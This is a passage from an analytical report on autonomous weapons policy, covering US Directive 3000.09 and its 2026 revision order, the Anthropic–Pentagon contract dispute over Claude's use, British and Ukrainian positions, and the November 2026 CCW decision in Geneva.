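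An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. This could be hard to apply to cheap drones, because Ukrainian teams retrain their recognition models whenever the season or the enemy's camouflage changes. The directive also requires that weapons can be reprogrammed quickly. If three officials had to sign off on every retrained model, the software would soon be out of date, but with no new approvals, the drones in use would differ from the weapon the officials had approved.

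It is hard to tell how strict the reviews are in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the rule took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a review. In August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the process had started, but would not give details because they were classified.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, criticised the omission and argued that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop.

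The requirements around the phrase make it more specific. Testing must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't send that request, so it would have to break off. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

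The directive sets no numerical limits for these requirements, such as a maximum search time or error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Of the accounts of control discussed earlier, the directive's approach is closest to the one in which a commander sets limits before launch, but the officials have to work out suitable limits for each weapon.

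The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's rule prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting a new target by itself if it lost its link, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version dropped this prohibition. A drone designed to choose a new target after losing its link would now count as autonomous and need senior approval.

The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. The three officials may approve any lawful weapon that passes the tests, including one that targets people.

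### The update due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

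The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify what should change. A week later Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, warning that a rushed update could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to expel American forces. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, and he thought Congress should write the human role into law.

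The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would write the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A future defense secretary could then no longer drop the requirement by rewriting a directive. But the bill doesn't define the phrase either, so the standard would be no clearer than it is now.

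Others want the directive to cover more than the weapon itself. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions, which people interpret differently. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can choose targets and direct drones to attack them without an operator. The House committee's version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

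The Pentagon is expanding its drone forces. It requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, 240 times the group's first budget of $225 million. In September Hegseth announced a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Oversight has grown much more slowly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. That office does not approve weapons, but weapons that use AI must comply with the strategy it oversees.

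### The dispute with Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) described Claude as widely used in the department for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

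The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Directive 3000.09 does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, so a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful, and the Pentagon's wording would have allowed Claude to be used in one.

According to the German broadcaster DW, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that AI systems were not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a person in ultimate control. This objection could stop applying as the systems improve, because it rests on their current reliability and not on the view that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself.

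The government's argument was about who should decide. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". NSPM-11 later made it policy that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The concern is reasonable, since an army can't rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during a war. But a limit that both sides sign in advance is different, because the Pentagon knows about it when it buys the model and can buy another one for the forbidden uses.

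In late February the Pentagon offered new contract language, which Anthropic said had made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026). Officials threatened to cancel the contract and to use a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply. In early March they declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) wrote in a court brief. The government had usually used this label for companies from hostile countries. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with the company.

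Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | The judge temporarily blocked the first designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 19 May | Federal appeals court in Washington | The judges heard the case and seemed sceptical of Anthropic's arguments |
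| Late August | Federal district court in California | The judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully |

The August ruling found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. The judge did not believe that officials feared sabotage, partly because they had continued to negotiate with the company immediately afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges in Washington accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but left the second designation in force. At the May hearing, the company's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a product could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). When Axios reported the August ruling,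 the Washington case was still open and the government was expected to appeal in California.

The California rulings leave open whether the Pentagon may put a language model in an autonomous weapon. They limit how it can punish a company for refusing, but it can still use other suppliers. Under NSPM-11, officials must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

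OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause forbids less than it seems to, because department policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon could also weaken the clause by changing that policy. Shortly before OpenAI's agreement, Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses of its models.

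### Where a language model would fit

None of these contracts affects the drones flying in Ukraine. Those drones run small vision models on cheap onboard computers, whereas Claude is a large language model that runs in data centres.

A language model is more likely to be part of the software that combines intelligence reports, proposes targets and assigns drones to them. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. If people approved those targets, the attacks were not fully autonomous, even if each approval took very little time. Anthropic's exception would apply only if the software could send a weapon against a target that no person had approved.

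This is also why the CSIS proposal matters. If software at a headquarters chose the coordinates for a Shahed and nobody checked them, the drone would be part of an autonomous weapon system, even though nothing on board had changed. The directive's definition can already be read that way, but its review procedure is designed for examining a particular weapon.

### British policy

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain's military was considering lethal strikes without human approval. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the attack or by setting limits on the weapon beforehand, so strikes without human approval would not necessarily conflict with the policy.

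British ministers have also said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This assurance covers less than it seems to, because British doctrine long applied "autonomous" only to machines that understand a commander's wider intent. No drone in Ukraine can do that, so even a drone that found and attacked people by their appearance could have fallen outside the definition. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a workable definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

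Royal Navy ships already carry the Phalanx, so what such weapons attack matters more than whether Britain has them. Allowing them to attack soldiers or vehicles on land, and not only missiles approaching a ship, would remove most of the conditions that make the Phalanx tolerable, even if the published policy stayed the same.

### Ukraine's position and its tests

Ukraine's stated position is stricter than the American directive. Its defence ministry says that a human decides whether to strike, and this is true of most of its operations. CSIS found that a typical FPV mission involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

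The reported tests near Chasiv Yar and in Crimea fit this position only if the ministry exempts tests, much as the Pentagon excludes them from "fielding". An exemption makes sense on a firing range, but a test against real soldiers is as likely to kill the wrong person as any other attack, and may be more likely to, since a test is meant to find out whether the weapon works.

Ukraine gives up little by keeping its official position while pilots can still choose most targets before jamming cuts the link. It would give up much more if Russian defences stopped pilots from doing this, or if it ran short of pilots. The ministry might then have to change the policy openly or start treating the launch as the human decision to attack.

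### Who may authorise a weapon that selects its own target

Someone has to approve each type of autonomous weapon, and someone has to order each attack with it. The United States, Britain and Ukraine differ most over approving the type of weapon.

| Country | Who approves the weapon | Who orders an attack with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding, unless an exemption or waiver applies | A commander, within the limits set for the weapon |
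| Britain | The 2022 policy names no particular official | A commander, with human involvement suited to the context |
| Ukraine | The ministry's public position names no one | A person must decide on the strike, which would rule out a weapon that selects its own target |

Britain and Ukraine also belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews. All three governments review their own weapons and usually keep the results secret.

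The United States has the most exact procedure, but Ukraine's stated position is stricter. To repeat the Chasiv Yar attack, an American commander would need a weapon that the senior officials had approved, or a waiver from the deputy secretary. The Ukrainian ministry's position rules out such an attack entirely, yet Ukraine is the only one of the three countries where one has reportedly taken place.

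## The Geneva talks and the decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but have not agreed on a binding international rule specifically for these weapons. Early on 21 November 2026 they agreed to write "an instrument" on the subject, but left open whether it would be a treaty. A report is due in 2028. The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine.

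The CCW's rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, and each binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. Governments agreed on that ban before any army had used such lasers in war, so it is an obvious precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### How one state can block a decision

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. In 2023 the parties told it to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

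An "instrument" can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so diplomats can agree to write one even if they disagree about whether it should be a treaty.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The advantage is that any rule they agree on has at least the consent of the major military powers, whose weapons matter most. But a state that wants no new rule only has to keep objecting, while states that want one have to keep making concessions.

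### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

The ICRC and many states want a treaty in two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC's president, repeated the call for both bans in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*).

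In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and radars, so under the rule autonomous weapons could not attack a house just because soldiers were using it.

These rules would affect the weapons discussed so far differently. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar reportedly attacked people, so the treaty would ban them. It would allow the Harpy, within limits, because the Harpy attacks radars. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia was looking for objects, so the ban on targeting people probably wouldn't have covered it. But the restriction on targeting objects would have ruled out the attack, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Ukraine's guidance modules could stay in use as long as a pilot chose each target.

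The distinction between people and objects is less clear than it sounds, because a drone that finds and attacks army lorries also kills their drivers, yet could still be legal under such a treaty. Supporters can reply that software is better at recognising lorries than at telling soldiers from civilians.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its report in early September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the report, the group defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator, resulting in loss of life. The definition doesn't apply if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time.

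According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that a particular formation the attackers have identified counts as a "specific" group of targets, but a category of objects from which the machine picks does not. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

The definition therefore covers the Chasiv Yar quadcopters but not the guidance modules. Whether it covers the Zaporizhzhia case depends on which counts as the target, the petrol station or the object the drone picked there.

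The text also leaves it unclear where a weapon system ends. *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft from that December, required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final version only requires them to be "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate computer checks it and whichever weapon is free attacks it. States might then have to review sensors and software that are not weapons in themselves. That would be a burden, but it would also bring targeting software at a headquarters under the rules.

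The report recommends that states keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. States should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and against people trusting the machine too readily. Responsibility for an attack can't pass to the machine.

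Agreement on these measures required deletions. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told delegates that he had removed one paragraph because some of them objected to "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The group also failed to agree on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it.

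France said the report contained "clear prohibitions", but the ICRC said the group had agreed only on general principles of humanitarian law. Both could be right if the prohibitions only restate existing law. The report includes neither of the two bans the ICRC proposed, although the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support.

### Support before the conference

By September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The same monitoring project had counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument in general. The numbers differ because a state can support a treaty without accepting this text as a basis for negotiation, and vice versa.

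The UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties in resolution 80/57 to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

The United States went into the Geneva talks wanting a non-binding document and five years to work on it, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, compares these proposals with the decision.

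| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | new protocol | draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft mandate at the conference | new protocol | draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | instrument of undecided nature | report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

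### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates kept working, but never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not carry out the formal review of the convention.

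Most states at first backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three quarters of its membership, which would probably have been enough if the CCW decided by vote.

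*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but the sequence of drafts shows how the majority lost.

By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for words they haven't agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

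At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. both terms had been removed, and the expert group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

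Under the decision, the group must set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for the first time on 1–5 March 2027. The conference also endorsed the elements from September.

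It is therefore undecided whether the instrument will be binding or contain any new prohibition. Any one state will have two more chances to block a binding protocol, because the group has to adopt its report by consensus and the parties then have to accept the recommendation by consensus. The group has only 20 days of meetings in two years to write the whole instrument, after taking 30 days to agree on its elements.

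The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out the discussions for years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

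The Swiss ministry has a point, since the previous mandate required only elements and this one requires a finished text. But the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than it seemed to at the time. The consensus rule would have applied with either word, so diplomats could produce a good treaty only if they all wanted one, and even a mandate to "negotiate" could have run for decades without a result.

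### The arguments for and against a treaty

Austria made the supporters' case at the preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria said the technology was advancing too quickly for more general discussion, and that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said after the conference that armies were already using such weapons and that delay put civilians at risk.

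A specific ban would also make some violations easier to judge. Under existing law, a court may have to decide whether a commander took feasible precautions or expected too much civilian harm, and both judgments depend on what the commander knew. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, the court could instead ask what the drone was set to attack. That might still be hard to prove, but it would not depend on how much harm anyone considered acceptable.

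The United States argued for a non-binding document because governments could amend it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Flexibility is a good argument for technical matters such as testing, where today's best practice may soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument when applied to a ban on targeting people, because the main objections to that practice concern judgement and dignity as well as the quality of the software. Governments could also ignore a non-binding document at any time.

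Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Existing law does forbid attacks on civilians, and a new treaty would not have protected the people at the petrol station if Russia had refused to join it. But if each government defines control for itself, one could decide that a crew is in control of a drone it has launched towards a city and cannot recall.

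India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. It also said that countries face different security conditions, and India does have two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders. Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that it was important for states with advanced technology to take part. A strict treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind states that were unlikely to build the weapons, but a text that Russia and the United States both accept may change very little.

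### The CCW, the General Assembly or a separate treaty

The easiest course is to continue in the CCW until 2028. This keeps every major military power in the talks, but it gives Russia and the United States no new reason to change their minds. In September, Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. No single state could then veto the conference, but the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt the protocol.

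The General Assembly decides by vote, so the 163 supporters could start negotiations there. The Arms Trade Treaty is the best precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Adopting a treaty by resolution doesn't bind states to it, though. China joined in 2020, but Russia and the United States still aren't parties.

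A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited interested governments to write a ban, and they opened it for signature 14 months later. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act in 2006, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. About 160 states now belong to the mine treaty and more than 100 to the cluster munitions treaty. Russia, the United States, China and India belong to neither.

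The mine ban still had some effect on states outside it. Open trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared, partly because so many possible buyers and sellers had joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly forbid its parties to sell them, and might make banks and manufacturers reluctant to finance or make them. It could do much less to limit trade in parts, because parts such as the Jetson Orin computer are civilian products.

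Such a ban would be harder to achieve for drones than for mines. By the 1990s mines were an old weapon that many armies could do without, and they were injuring thousands of civilians every year. Autonomous drones have few documented victims so far, and generals expect them to become much more important. Governments may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty.

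Supporters of a treaty also disagree about where to negotiate it. In September, South Africa called for a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, and South Korea and India also opposed parallel efforts. They took these positions before the conference failed to launch negotiations. If they still hold them, a separate treaty would start with the support of fewer than 98 states.

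### What each route could verify

Autonomous drones are much harder to count than mines. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and an inspector can recognise a mine whatever its owner plans to do with it. A drone with a camera and a small computer may need a pilot one day and choose its own targets the next, after a technician has loaded new software. The drone looks the same afterwards, and the technician can restore the old software before an inspection.

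The group's definition doesn't make clear how to treat such a drone. It covers any system that "is capable of" choosing and attacking a target, and in den Bosch stressed that a system's intended purpose is irrelevant. If capability includes what a drone could do after an update, the definition might cover huge numbers of drones that only ever fly with a pilot. If it includes only the software already installed, a drone could stay outside the definition until minutes before an attack. A duty to review modified weapons would partly solve this problem, but the group could not agree on one. The United States and France listed it among the subjects that needed more work.

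Governments are also reluctant to show anyone their software. Türkiye stated for the record that the report doesn't require states to share source code or training data. States have military as well as commercial reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who could study the recognition model could design better decoys.

Some checks would not require access to the code. An army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved version, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. Investigators who recovered a readable computer from a drone could check whether it had been running an approved version. The army could also keep sealed records of launch settings and open them after a suspicious strike. Both methods would help a government show that it obeyed the rules, but neither would stop it from withholding the records or failing to register the software it used.

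A rule about hardware would be easier to enforce. If a treaty required every attack drone to carry a working control link, a wreck without a receiver or cable would be evidence of a violation. Investigators reported drone wreckage without antennas in Zaporizhzhia, so this evidence can survive a strike. But the rule would also forbid ordinary Shaheds, which fly to a fixed point without a link, unless the treaty made an exception for them. An army could then claim that exception for drones that search for targets. And finding a receiver would not prove that anyone had used it to control the drone.

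Outsiders' ability to check compliance depends partly on where states write the rules. In the CCW, intrusive inspections would need the consent of Russia, the United States and Türkiye, so a CCW instrument is more likely to rely on voluntary reports. The United States and India have suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the rules. Willing states could accept much stricter inspections in a separate treaty, but these would cover only the states that joined, and the armies that cause most concern would probably stay outside.

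Without a treaty, a majority of the General Assembly could still set up a way to investigate reported uses of autonomous weapons. In 1987 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to do this for chemical and biological weapons, and UN inspectors used that authority in Syria in 2013. Ukraine would probably have let a similar team examine the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, and the team's findings would have been more persuasive than those of a country at war. But if the drone kept no readable record of its launch settings, the team would have had to ask Russia for them.
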